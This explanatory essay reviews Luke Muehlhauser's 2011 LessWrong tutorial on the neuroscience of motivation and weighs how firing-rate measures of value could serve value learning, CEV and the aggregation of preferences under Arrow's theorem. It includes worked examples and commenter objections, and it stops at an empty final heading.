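# Luke Muehlhauser's "A Crash Course in the Neuroscience of Human Motivation" and its use for value learning

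## What the post is and the ideas it starts from

"A Crash Course in the Neuroscience of Human Motivation" is a tutorial of about twenty pages on how the brain assigns value to things and chooses between them. Luke Muehlhauser published it under the name lukeprog on 19 August 2011 on LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. He starts with everyday and economic explanations of action, then covers recordings from single neurons in monkeys, and concludes that certain neurons encode how much an option is worth to the chooser. He meant the post as groundwork for a theory of ethics and for building an AI that wants what people want. Whether it can serve either purpose depends on whether the brain holds a single measurable quantity of value and, if it does, whether that quantity is what a person values.

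Muehlhauser was new to AI research at the time. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled starting as an intern at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the risks of smarter-than-human AI and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2011) introduced him as its new research fellow in an interview on 15 September 2011 and asked him why an AI had to want the same things we want. By January 2012 he was its executive director.

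The ethical project dates from April 2011, when Muehlhauser announced in *Heading Toward* a series on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. He promised to end the series with the consequences for "Friendly AI", the LessWrong term for an AI whose goals are good for people. By August he had written four posts in the series and twenty-one others just to supply background, but the next instalment still required knowledge that most readers lacked. So, as an experiment, he wrote one long tutorial instead of another twenty short posts.

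Muehlhauser treated brain science as a preliminary because of the kind of metaethics he had in mind. In *Quick thoughts on empathic metaethics* he describes an "austere" approach, in which the philosopher asks people what they mean by "right" and then tells them what is right in that sense. Most people can't say what they mean, so an "empathic" philosopher would help them find out by decoding the mental processes that make them ask moral questions. One LessWrong commenter questioned this plan, asking what you would do next even if you had a complete trace of the neural events that lead someone to ask a moral question.

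Muehlhauser wanted to summarise the mainstream scientific picture rather than defend it, because arguing for it would take a couple of 500-page books. He named the two books he had relied on most, Paul Glimcher's *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* (2010) and the *Handbook of Reward and Decision Making*. Neuroeconomics studies economic choice by examining the brain, and Glimcher is one of its leading researchers. In a footnote, Muehlhauser acknowledges that much of the tutorial, from the point where it turns to the brain, summarises and paraphrases Glimcher's book.

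That relies heavily on one man's synthesis, and Muehlhauser knew that the field was split. In *The Neuroscience of Desire*, an earlier post from 2011, he described a dispute over whether the brain has several valuation systems that can put inconsistent values on the same action, or whether they all feed one final valuation. He thought it too close to call but leaned towards the single valuation because Glimcher had argued for it so well. In May, commenting on a LessWrong summary of the book, *[REVIEW] Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis*, he was more uneasy that Glimcher concluded so much from studies of eye movements, when other neuroeconomists denied that the brain encodes anything like utility outside such specialised tasks. The tutorial has a short passage on whether eye movements can stand in for choices about lovers and smartphones, but it doesn't mention the dispute.

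Muehlhauser never wrote the metaethical sequel in the form he had promised. Writing as lukeprog (2017), he called the series unfinished in *No-Nonsense Metaethics* and closed it with a few pages adapted from a report for his employer, the Open Philanthropy Project. Within days of posting the tutorial, he corrected errors that commenters had found, and he issued a new PDF on 23 August 2011. The tutorial still reflects the neuroscience of 2011.

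### Value learning, value extraction and CEV

The AI side of the project starts from a problem described by Muehlhauser and Helm in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. If a self-improving AI could become too powerful to stop, it needs to want what we want before then, but we find it hard to specify what we want. Simple specifications can fail badly. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Value learning is the problem of getting an AI to learn what people value and act on it, so that nobody has to write those values down. Value extraction means obtaining a person's values from behaviour or brain activity, as input to the AI's goals. If values are encoded in firing rates, value extraction has something to measure. Muehlhauser mentions this hope in a single parenthesis in his preface, where he says that we don't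 really know what we want and that looking at the algorithms that produce human wanting might help.

The smiley-face example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's main theorist and the most prominent writer on LessWrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, wherever people's extrapolated wishes agree. The proposal took the essay's name, shortened to CEV. In its basic example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, and giving him A would not help him. In harder cases, the AI might work out a person's volition by starting from a complete readout of their brain-state and then doing what Yudkowsky calls "something complicated". He named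 some of the ways this could fail. The extrapolation may be unpredictable ("spread"). A person's wishes may contradict each other ("muddle"), as with someone who would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. The result may also be so far from what the person is like now that no explanation would make them understand it ("distance").

Muehlhauser later proposed ways for neuroscience to contribute to CEV, but Fred's case shows a limit of this approach. While the boxes are still shut, Fred's brain presumably assigns more value to box A, so even a perfect measurement of that value would indicate the wrong box.

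### Folk psychology

The tutorial starts with the everyday account of action, in which people have beliefs and desires and do what they believe will satisfy their desires. In Muehlhauser's example, he wants a cookie and believes there are cookies in the kitchen, so he has a reason to walk there. But he also wants to stay on the sofa, and he believes a friend in the kitchen will bring him a cookie if he asks nicely, so he asks. Philosophers call this account folk psychology, and it works fairly well for predicting what our friends will do.

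To challenge folk psychology, Muehlhauser quotes the philosopher Paul Churchland, who argued in 1981 that it is a stagnant theory. Churchland's reasons were that people had to stop using it to explain things like the wind and the moon, that it has hardly changed since the Greeks, and that its categories show no sign of fitting into the physical sciences. Muehlhauser adds his own example, in which he has reprogrammed a keyboard as a prank to swap the L and P keys. He knows they are swapped, but when he tries to type "Luke", he follows his usual habit and the screen shows "Puke". He typed intentionally but did not do what he believed would satisfy his desire.

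This refutation is a bit hasty, since ordinary people know that habits exist. But it shows that an intentional act can fail to reveal what the person wanted. Anyone who tries to infer values from behaviour has to account for this.

### Expected utility

Economists gave folk psychology a mathematical form. Probability measures the strength of a belief, and utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the chooser, not its objective amount. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

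Muehlhauser's example has two boxes. The red one has a 10% chance of holding $1,000,000 and is otherwise empty, while the blue one holds $10,000 for certain. The red box's expected value is 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, ten times the blue box's. Many people would still take the blue box, which can make sense if they are maximizing expected utility rather than expected money. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the red box has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and the blue box also has 100, so the chooser has no preference. If utility is the cube root, the red box has 10 and the blue box has about 21.5, so the chooser prefers the blue box.

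Muehlhauser treats the declining worth of extra money and the dislike of risk as separate reasons to take the blue box. Standard expected utility theory treats them as the same reason. *VNM expected utility theory*, a 2010 LessWrong post by Academian, explains that refusing to stake $100 on a 10% chance of $1,000 just means that, for you, $100 has more than a tenth of the utility of $1,000 (taking the utility of nothing as zero). But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the idea that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences.

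Ordinal utility only ranks options. If someone prefers apples to oranges and oranges to pears, the numbers 3, 2, 1 describe this as well as 100, 2, 1 do. Cardinal utility also measures how large the differences between options are. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the "VNM" in Academian's title, showed how to derive cardinal utilities from choices between gambles. If the apple has utility 1 and the pear 0, the utility of the orange is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between an orange for certain and a gamble that gives an apple with probability p and otherwise a pear.

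The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If U describes a person's choices, so does a·U + b for any positive a. For the same reason, one cannot simply add or compare different people's utilities. Academian also stresses that these numbers describe decisions, not well-being. The claim that neurons encode utility in their firing rates is therefore a strong one, because those rates would give utility a natural zero and unit, which choices alone cannot provide.

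Since Milton Friedman's essays of 1953, most economists have claimed only that people choose *as if* they maximised expected utility, whatever goes on in their heads. Utility is then a summary of choices, so a choice can hardly be a mistake. The *Foundations* review gives a good example of what this leaves out. A man and a woman have an affair at a conference, and both later think it was a mistake. An economist would record a revealed preference, while a psychologist would at least consider that the two might be right. The reviewer says Glimcher wants to replace this theory of "as if" with a theory of "because".

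The "as if" theory is also easy to adjust to fit new results. When George Loewenstein asked students in 1987 what they would pay for a kiss from a celebrity of their choice, they put the highest value on a kiss three days away, which contradicted every existing model. In 2001 Andrew Caplin and John Leahy accounted for this by adding the pleasure of anticipation to the utility function. The change is sensible, but if economists can add a new term for each result that doesn't fit, the theory rules out less than it seems to.

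### The independence axiom and its correction

The theory rules out violations of the independence axiom, but Muehlhauser at first described the axiom incorrectly. He wrote that anyone who prefers an apple to an orange must also prefer an apple plus a little extra apple to an orange plus the same amount of extra apple. A commenter pointed out that the theory doesn't require this. You may prefer one apple to one orange and still prefer an orange plus a fifth of an apple to one and a fifth apples, because you don't like having too much apple.

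The axiom concerns mixtures of probabilities, not of goods. For any outcomes A, B and C, and any probability p above zero, a person prefers A to B if and only if that person prefers

(A with probability p, otherwise C) to (B with probability p, otherwise C).

In the commenter's example, if you prefer an apple to an orange, you must prefer a gamble with a 72% chance of an apple and a 28% chance of a cat to one with a 72% chance of an orange and a 28% chance of a cat. The cat is equally likely in both gambles, so it should not affect the choice. The gambles' expected utilities differ by p × [U(A) − U(B)], which does not depend on C, the cat. Muehlhauser replied "Fixed, thanks!" and added the example to the tutorial. Another reader thought Glimcher's book might contain the same mistake.

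People do break the correct axiom, as Maurice Allais found in 1953. In the usual dollar version, many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from each side, so their preference should not change.

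Some violations look reasonable. Academian discusses a parent who doesn't mind whether her son or her daughter gets a car, but would rather toss a coin because that is fair. Under the axiom, she should be indifferent to the coin toss as well. Her preference can be made consistent with the axiom by including "won it in a fair toss" in the outcome, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that the chooser doesn't care about the source of the randomness, and she does. This is a problem for value learning because an AI that fits a utility function to human choices assumes a structure that those choices don't quite have. It must decide which departures are errors and which, like the parent's, express something the person cares about.

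### Reinforcement learning

The third model came from behaviourist psychology. A pigeon in a box hits a lever by accident and gets sugar water; after a few more accidents it presses the lever on purpose. Computer scientists developed this idea into reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Muehlhauser takes his account from the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. They define reward as what a situation yields immediately, and value as the total reward to expect from that situation onwards. A situation with no immediate reward can therefore have a high value because rewards tend to follow it.

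The program has to estimate these values from experience. Temporal difference learning does this by moving the estimate for one situation towards the reward and estimated value that follow it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- V(s) is the current estimate of the value of situation s, and V(s′) that of the next situation, s′.
- r is the reward received on the way from s to s′.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor: the lower it is, the less later rewards count.
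- α, a small positive fraction, is the step size, which sets how far a single experience shifts the estimate.

The quantity in square brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the program got (counting the future reward it now predicts) and the reward it had predicted.

Muehlhauser illustrates the rule with noughts and crosses, where the value of a position is the estimated probability of winning from it. Won positions have a value of 1, lost or drawn positions have a value of 0, and all others start with a guess of 0.5. There are no rewards along the way and no discounting, so r = 0 and γ = 1, and the rule simplifies to the version he prints, V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]. If the program moves from a position it rates at 0.5 to one it rates at 0.9, with α = 0.1, the error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the estimate for the earlier position rises by a tenth of that,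 to 0.54. If the same thing happens in the next game, the estimate rises to 0.576. Over many games, information about which positions win spreads backwards from the end of the game to the opening. The program also occasionally makes a random move, because otherwise it would never discover that a position it rates poorly is good.

Such a learner can start out ignorant if it gets many tries. Someone who gets only one try needs an accurate model of the world and an expected-utility calculation. Muehlhauser presents this as the dividing line between the two approaches, though it isn't quite so clean, because Sutton and Barto also allow a learner to have a model and plan with it. Still, learning from stored results explains the swapped keys, because thousands of rewarded keystrokes outweigh one new belief about L and P.

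The LessWrong writer Yvain, whom Muehlhauser quotes, drew a much broader conclusion, that minds are "behavior-executors and not utility-maximizers". If that were entirely true, value extraction would have no utility function to recover, only behaviors learned from past rewards. Muehlhauser thought the truth was more complicated, because neuroscientists recording from monkeys had found cells that seemed to encode expected utility.

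## How the post says the brain values and chooses

Muehlhauser opens his discussion of neuroscience by saying that the economist William Stanley Jevons was wrong to doubt, in 1871, that anyone would ever directly measure "the feelings of the human heart". To support this, he first describes how animals learn what to expect, then the neurons that trigger an action.

### Dopamine and learning

Wolfram Schultz recorded from single neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in monkeys. At unpredictable times, the monkeys heard a tone and then got a drop of water from a spout. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the water came. Over time this burst faded and a burst at the tone replaced it. If Schultz then gave water without the tone, the burst at the water came back. If he played the tone and withheld the water, the neurons fired below their baseline rate.

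Read Montague and Peter Dayan noticed that these patterns matched the reward prediction error in temporal difference learning, r + γV(s′) − V(s). For example, if a drop of water is worth 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the tone has a value of 0 before training and 1 afterwards.

| Event | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Water, before training | 1 − 0 = 1 | burst |
| Tone, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | burst |
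| Water following the tone, after training | 1 − 1 = 0 | baseline |
| Water without the tone, after training | 1 − 0 = 1 | burst |
| Tone without water, after training | 0 − 1 = −1 | below baseline |

The tone still causes a burst after training because it comes at irregular times that the monkey can't predict. In a later review, *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015) concluded that these brief dopamine responses signal an error in utility, which depends on the animal's preferences as well as the physical amount of the reward.

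Still, there are many versions of the temporal difference model, and one of them might fit by luck. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean worked out what all prediction-error models have in common and reduced it to three axioms. Roughly, they are:

- If one prize produces a stronger signal than another when both come from the same gamble, it does so for every gamble that could yield both.
- If a prize produces a stronger signal when it comes from one gamble than from another, so does every other prize that both gambles could yield.
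- If people are certain which prize they will get, the signal is the same whatever the prize is.

A signal that violates any of these axioms can't be a reward prediction error, however one measures rewards and expectations. In 2010 Caplin, Dean, Glimcher and Robb Rutledge scanned people's brains while they won and lost small sums in gambles. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives a lot of dopamine, satisfied all three axioms. This is better evidence than a good fit, since a clear violation would have ruled out the whole class of models. But the scanner measured blood oxygen, so the link to dopamine is indirect.

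Muehlhauser explains that the brain stores what it learns in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Before training, the cells that detect food in Pavlov's dogs drive the cells that control salivation, while the cells that respond to a bell barely affect them. If Pavlov rings the bell as he feeds a dog, the bell cells and the salivation cells fire together, and eventually the bell alone makes the dog salivate. Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo observed this kind of strengthening in the rabbit hippocampus in 1973.

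Hebb's rule alone would strengthen connections whether or not they led to anything good. In 1993 Jeff Wickens proposed adding dopamine to the rule. In his version, joint activity at some synapses strengthens the connection if dopamine is present and may weaken it if dopamine is absent. Glimcher uses this to explain how a single error signal can produce learning throughout the brain. Dopamine neurons release dopamine over a wide area after an unexpected reward, but only the synapses that were just active change. One commenter objected that the post made Hebbian learning sound like a single, well-understood mechanism. In the current text, Muehlhauser claims only that we understand "some forms" of it.

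### Neurons that prepare a movement

The evidence on choice comes from what Muehlhauser calls the final common path, the last stage every action passes through before it reaches the muscles. He places the choice circuit, the neurons in which options compete just before an action, in this path.

In 1976 Jun Tanji and Edward Evarts recorded neurons in the motor cortex of rhesus monkeys that pushed or pulled for a drop of water. As Muehlhauser describes the task, a coloured light meant that one of the two movements would soon earn the water. A second later, a direction cue showed which one, and then a "go" cue allowed the monkey to move. After the light, neurons for pushing and neurons for pulling both became weakly active. After the direction cue, the neurons for the rewarded movement doubled their firing rate and the others fell back to baseline. At the "go" cue, the active neurons passed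 the threshold for movement.

Muehlhauser says it is tempting to think that the monkey first gives each movement a 50% chance of earning the water, then updates to 100% for one and 0% for the other. Michele Basso and Robert Wurtz later ran a similar experiment with eye movements, using one, two, four or eight possible targets. The neural activity for each target was weaker when there were more targets, as if the monkey were dividing its expectations evenly between them.

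These two experiments don't show that the neurons encode expected utility, because only the probability of the reward changed, not its utility. The firing rates could just as well reflect the probability alone, or how ready the monkey was to move. Tanji and Evarts's title describes "anticipatory activity" related to an intended movement, and Basso and Wurtz's mentions only "target probability".

The moving-dots experiments show how this activity changes as evidence comes in. A monkey watches flickering dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest move at random. It earns a reward for looking in the direction the group moves, but in the basic version it has to wait two seconds before looking. When most dots moved right, the neurons for a rightward eye movement increased their firing rapidly. When only 5% did, their firing rose slowly.

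Michael Shadlen and colleagues then let the monkeys answer whenever they liked. The monkeys answered quickly when the motion was clear and slowly when it was ambiguous. In both cases, the firing rate of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of cortex that helps to direct the eyes, rose to about the same level just before the movement. This suggests that the monkey acts when the evidence reaches a threshold. In *Decision-making with multiple alternatives*, Anne Churchland, Kiani and Shadlen compared two possible directions with four. With four, firing started lower but ended at the same level. That fits both Shadlen's threshold and the weaker activity that Basso and Wurtz saw with more targets.

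Muehlhauser connects these results to two rules from economics. Under a winner-take-all rule, the strongest signal suppresses the others, which amounts to choosing the option with the highest value ("argmax"). Under a threshold rule, the chooser takes the first option that is good enough, like a seller who accepts any offer above a reservation price. He cites a 2008 model by Feng Liu and Xiao-Jing Wang in which a single circuit can implement both rules.

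These monkeys were choosing movements, but people also choose things like phones and partners. To explain such choices, Muehlhauser relies on work by Gregory Horwitz, whose monkeys chose between a red and a green option that appeared in random places on the screen. The monkeys therefore had to attach value to a colour rather than to looking left or right. The choice neurons behaved as before, so values attached to objects can reach the circuit that selects movements. Muehlhauser admits that we don't know much about how this works, and choosing a colour is also much simpler than choosing a partner.

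### Noise and random utility

Almost everyone choosing between a 50% chance of $5 and a 25% chance of $5 takes the 50% chance every time. As the prize for the 25% lottery goes up, people eventually switch to it, but gradually. Over some range of prizes, the same person facing the same choice sometimes picks one lottery and sometimes the other.

Daniel McFadden won a Nobel Prize in economics for work on random utility models, in which each option's utility is a draw from a distribution, usually a bell curve, and the person picks the option with the higher draw. Neurons offer a physical reason for this randomness, because a neuron's firing rate is an average and its spike count varies from one second to the next. Muehlhauser assumes that this variation is Poisson noise, which means the variance of the count equals its mean. A neuron that averages 50 spikes per second will typically be off by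 about seven, the square root of 50. If one option's neurons average 50 and another's average 45, the person will often choose the worse option.

Such a choice may or may not be a mistake. In Muehlhauser's account of McFadden's model, the person's preferences themselves vary, so someone who picks the option with the lower average may want it more at that moment. In *The Neuroscience of Desire*, Muehlhauser says instead that noise sometimes makes us fail to do what we most want to do. This treats the average firing rate as the true utility and variation around it as error. The recordings fit either interpretation, but anyone who wants to extract values from them has to choose one. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) later addressed the link between brain measurements and random choice directly.

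### Waiting for juice

The best evidence in the post that neurons encode subjective value comes from a 2010 experiment by Kenway Louie and Glimcher. They repeatedly offered two monkeys a choice between a small amount of juice now and a larger amount later. On one day, for example, the choice was between 0.13 ml immediately and 0.2 ml after 2, 4, 8 or 12 seconds. They used the monkeys' choices to work out how steeply each one discounted delayed juice, and found that one was more impatient than the other.

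A commenter who looked up the paper noted that the discounting was hyperbolic, which means that a delay of T seconds multiplies the value of a reward by

1 / (1 + kT),

where a larger k means less patience. Suppose that k = 0.05 and that utility is proportional to the amount of juice. After 8 seconds, the larger reward is worth 0.2 / 1.4, or about 0.143 ml of immediate juice, so the monkey waits. After 12 seconds it is worth 0.2 / 1.6 = 0.125 ml, so the monkey takes the 0.13 ml. A monkey with k = 0.1 would already give up at 8 seconds, when the larger reward is worth only about 0.111 ml.

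Louie and Glimcher also recorded from LIP while the monkeys chose. The neurons fired most for 0.2 ml with no delay and less as the delay grew. According to Muehlhauser, the same discount function described each monkey's choices and its neurons' firing.

This result goes beyond the push-pull and eye-movement experiments because the amount of juice stayed the same and the monkey was certain to get it. A neuron that tracked only amount and probability would not have changed its firing. One that tracked delay alone would have, but there is no reason to expect its firing to match each monkey's impatience. However, the experiment used only two monkeys, so there was only one difference in impatience to compare with the firing.

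### Values relative to the other options

A brain that encodes value in firing rates has to represent values that vary more widely than the rates can. A house may be worth hundreds of thousands of times more than a cup of ice cream, but neurons can't fire faster than about 500 times per second, according to a news article from WashU Medicine, the medical school of Washington University in St. Louis. One solution is to encode how much an option is worth compared with the alternatives.

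Michael Dorris and Glimcher found signs of this in 2004, when monkeys played the inspection game against a computer. In this game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. If both play well, working and shirking have the same expected utility for the employee, who would otherwise always pick the better one. When Dorris and Glimcher changed the payoffs, the monkeys changed how often they shirked, but the neurons' average firing stayed about the same. One would expect this if the neurons encode an option's utility relative to its alternative.

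Glimcher argues that the brain can't store only relative values. Someone might learn that A, worth $1,000,000, is better than B, worth $100,000, and separately that C, worth $1,000, is better than D, worth $100. If she remembers only that B was the worse option in its pair and C the better one, she will choose C over B and give up $99,000. People mostly don't do this, so the brain must store something closer to absolute value somewhere.

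Divisive normalization allows for both. David Heeger had found that neurons in the visual cortex respond to a feature in proportion to how strongly it stands out from its surroundings. Such a code saves effort, because a brain in a world full of orange dots would waste spikes by reporting every one of them. Glimcher (2022) describes this as efficient coding, the idea that neurons carry as much information per spike as possible. Muehlhauser suggests that the choice circuit uses the same method for value. In its standard form,

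R = K·V / (σ + sum of all V)

- R is the firing rate of the neurons for one option, and V is that option's value.
- The sum covers every option on offer, including this one.
- K is the maximum firing rate.
- σ is a constant that keeps the rate low when everything on offer is worth little.

Suppose K = 100, σ = 5, and an apple is worth 10. The neurons encoding the apple's value fire at 100 × 10 / (5 + 10 + 5) = 50 spikes per second when the other option is an orange worth 5. If a mango worth 30 replaces the orange, the rate falls to 100 × 10 / (5 + 10 + 30), or about 22 spikes per second, even though the apple is still worth 10.

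The formula divides every option's value by the same number, so it doesn't reverse anyone's preferences. It also takes V as an input, so something upstream of the choice circuit has to supply a value that doesn't depend on the other options. In principle, a researcher who knew K and σ and could record the neurons for every option could work backwards to V. In practice this gets harder as the options get better, because the total firing rate levels off and noise would soon hide the differences. The total rate is 75 when the values add up to 15, about 97 when the values add up to 150, and 99.7 when the values add up to 1,500.

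Noise also has a larger effect when there are more options. In a lecture, Glimcher (2017) combined normalization with random firing to predict that the set of options changes how people choose. In the example, the apple's neurons fire at 50 and the orange's at 25 when these are the only two fruits. Adding the mango lowers the rates to 20 and 10. If spikes are counted for one second with Poisson noise, the chance that the orange's neurons fire more than the apple's rises from roughly 1 in 500 to roughly 1 in 30.

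Muehlhauser therefore expects mistakes to become more common as the number of options grows, until choices look random. He cites a well-known study of shoppers choosing jam as preliminary support. He also predicts that noise will sometimes make people violate the independence axiom, and that they will practically ignore it when there are very many options. Economists' earlier models hadn't predicted this, so here the neuroscience adds a new prediction as well as redescribing known behaviour.

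### Gains and losses from a reference point

Values also depend on what the chooser has and expects. Glimcher imagines an animal that is hungry but not thirsty. It walks west, finds a lake and doesn't enjoy the water. The next day it walks east and finds delicious fruit. If it remembers only how good each experience felt, it will walk east again when it wakes up thirsty, away from the lake.

In standard economics, the animal avoids this by storing objective facts about water and sugar, then working out how much more of each would help in its current state. But the brain doesn't seem to store objective amounts. Our senses register changes from a baseline. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in prospect theory that people value outcomes similarly, as gains or losses from a reference point, which is called reference dependence.

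Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that the reference point is often what a person expected, rather than what the person already has. An employee who expected $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if the $50,000 makes the employee richer than before. In their model, a shopper who was fairly sure of buying a pair of shoes will pay more for them, because going home without them would feel like a loss. A shopper who expected a low price will pay less, because a high price would also feel like a loss.

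This is irrational under expected utility theory, since the shoes are the same. Glimcher considers it an unavoidable result of how the brain encodes information, and Muehlhauser says that evolution gave up some rationality for efficiency. For value extraction, this means that a measurement of how much someone values the shoes partly reflects what they expected to happen in the shop.

### The post's conclusions and the dispute over spikes

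Muehlhauser ends with a list of what we have learned:

- Utilities are real numbers from 0 to 1,000, measured in spikes per second.
- An option's mean utility is the mean firing rate of particular neurons in the choice circuit.
- Mean utilities predict choices with some randomness, as in random utility models.
- Utilities are cardinal, and neurons encode them relative to their baseline firing rate.
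- The choice circuit receives expected utilities that are noisy and normalized.
- Errors increase with the number of options.
- A winner-take-all rule or a threshold makes the final choice.

The first claim reflects an established position in neuroeconomics. *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (2018), a handbook chapter, reports that many neuroeconomists believe consistent choosers behave as they do because their brains represent subjective value in spikes per second.

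Several LessWrong readers objected to it. One asked where the range of 0 to 1,000 came from and argued that rate coding, in which a neuron conveys a quantity by how fast it fires, was largely out of date. A single neuron needs time to convey a large number this way, whereas a group of N neurons can convey any number from 0 to N within about ten milliseconds by how many of them fire. Another commenter replied that this is still a rate, summed over a population, and that the real debate is whether the exact timing of spikes carries extra information. Muehlhauser answered that he had claimed only that firing rates predict choices in the best models of the choice circuit, not that rate coding was all there is.

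That is a reasonable defence of rate coding, but it doesn't explain the range. The figure of 1,000, twice the practical maximum that WashU Medicine gives, may come from the roughly one millisecond that a neuron needs to recover after a spike. The exact maximum matters little, though, because normalization means that the apple has no fixed number of spikes. One reader thought that a limit on firing rates lent some support to bounded utility functions, which cap how good any outcome can be. But the limit applies to R, and V could still be unbounded.

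Another reader downvoted the post over the same claim, because "utility" on LessWrong means something much more complicated, and an outcome with negative utility in that sense could still have a positive firing rate. The post now has a parenthesis in which Muehlhauser explains that by "utility" he means only a quantity for predicting choices from firing rates. This makes the claim easier to defend but less useful for ethics. Differences between firing rates have a size, so the numbers are cardinal, but that size depends on the other available options. Spikes also don't give different people a common scale. Schultz, who thinks that neurons physically implement value, still calls preferences "incomparable between individuals".

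The post leaves open where values come from and where the brain stores them. Muehlhauser says dozens of brain-scanning studies link subjective value to activity in the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, and that at least five other regions probably contribute. He considers theories of how these regions produce subjective value too speculative to discuss. Glimcher's list of open questions starts with where utility is stored and how it reaches the choice circuit. It also includes how the brain represents probabilities, how it trades one good off against another, and how a utility function changes with the chooser's state, such as hunger. The recordings Muehlhauser relies on measure the values of options in front of a monkey in the last seconds before it moves. Value extraction would also need the values of things a person isn't currently choosing between.

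## From firing rates to human values: the proposals and the objections

Five weeks after the tutorial, Muehlhauser applied its main result to AI. Suppose an AI has extracted everyone's preferences from their behaviour and brain activity, and has worked out what each person would want on reflection, as CEV requires. People may still disagree, so the AI needs a way to combine their preferences. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Muehlhauser argued that neuroscience had removed a well-known obstacle to combining them (lukeprog, 2011).

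### Combining people's preferences

The obstacle is a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) introduces it with three voters who rank three options. The first voter's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle. Arrow proved that other voting rules have similar trouble. With at least three options and two people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meets all of these conditions:

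- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, never a circle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.
- The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

Muehlhauser wanted an AI's utility function to meet much the same conditions. Arrow's rules take only ordinal rankings as input, but Muehlhauser thought the tutorial had shown that preferences in the brain are cardinal, with spikes per second as their natural unit. An AI could then combine firing rates instead of rankings. Muehlhauser and Helm repeated in a footnote to their 2012 chapter that Arrow's theorem is a severe problem only if preferences are modelled ordinally.

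The simplest way to combine firing rates is to add them. Suppose Ann's neurons fire at 20 spikes per second for option x and 10 for option y, while Bob's fire at 10 for x and 15 for y. Option x wins by 30 to 25. If Bob's rates were tripled to 30 and 45, y would win by 55 to 50, although Bob would still make all the same choices, including choices between gambles. If the AI multiplies Ann's rates by a and Bob's by b, x wins when b is less than 2a, but Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine a and b.

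Wei Dai, a prominent LessWrong commenter, had already objected to the argument that Bob's numbers shouldn't be tripled because his neurons really do fire at 10 and 15. Even if a brain represents its preferences on one particular scale, Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to use that scale to decide how much each person counts, because people whose neurons happened to fire faster would get more say. Another commenter imagined modifying himself so that all his utilities were a hundred times larger. His own decisions would stay the same, but he would have many more "votes". Muehlhauser replied that he didn't know how to solve the problem and that it was beyond the scope of his post.

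It is hard to treat this as a separate problem, though, because Arrow's impossibility result returns if it isn't solved. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to cardinal utilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he proved that cardinal utilities avoid the impossibility only if they can also be compared between people. If nothing fixes how Bob's units compare with Ann's, a rule has to give the same result whichever units Bob uses. Adding utilities fails this test in the example above, and no rule can pass it and also meet Arrow's conditions.

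The footnote is therefore wrong as it stands. Cardinal utilities also aren't necessary to escape the theorem. If people grade options as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", and mean the same things by these words, ranking the options by their median grade meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. These grades are only ordinal, but they are comparable between people. Muehlhauser and Helm mention the difficulty of comparing utility between people earlier in the chapter, as a problem for other theories, but they don't connect it to the footnote.

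Firing rates also have their own problem, because normalization makes them depend on the other options. Suppose someone adds an option z that Ann values so highly that her rates for x and y fall to a quarter, while Bob thinks z is worthless and his rates stay the same. The totals are now 5 + 10 = 15 for x and 2.5 + 15 = 17.5 for y, so y now beats x even though neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind about x or y. This breaks one of the conditions in Muehlhauser's post, that a new option should not change the group's preference between two old ones.

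An AI's designers could choose a common scale by convention, such as 0 for each person's worst option and 1 for the best. If x and y were the only options, Ann and Bob would then tie. Choosing a scale means deciding how much each person's preferences count, and the designers can't get that decision from neural recordings.

Scott Alexander, the LessWrong writer quoted earlier as Yvain, objected instead that Muehlhauser was describing something close to "wanting", whereas CEV should start from something closer to "approving". A smoker who reaches for a cigarette wants it, and the neurons in his choice circuit presumably fire strongly for it, but he may wish he didn't smoke. If Alexander was right, an AI that added up firing rates perfectly would still be measuring what people want rather than what they approve of.

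### The hidden utility function

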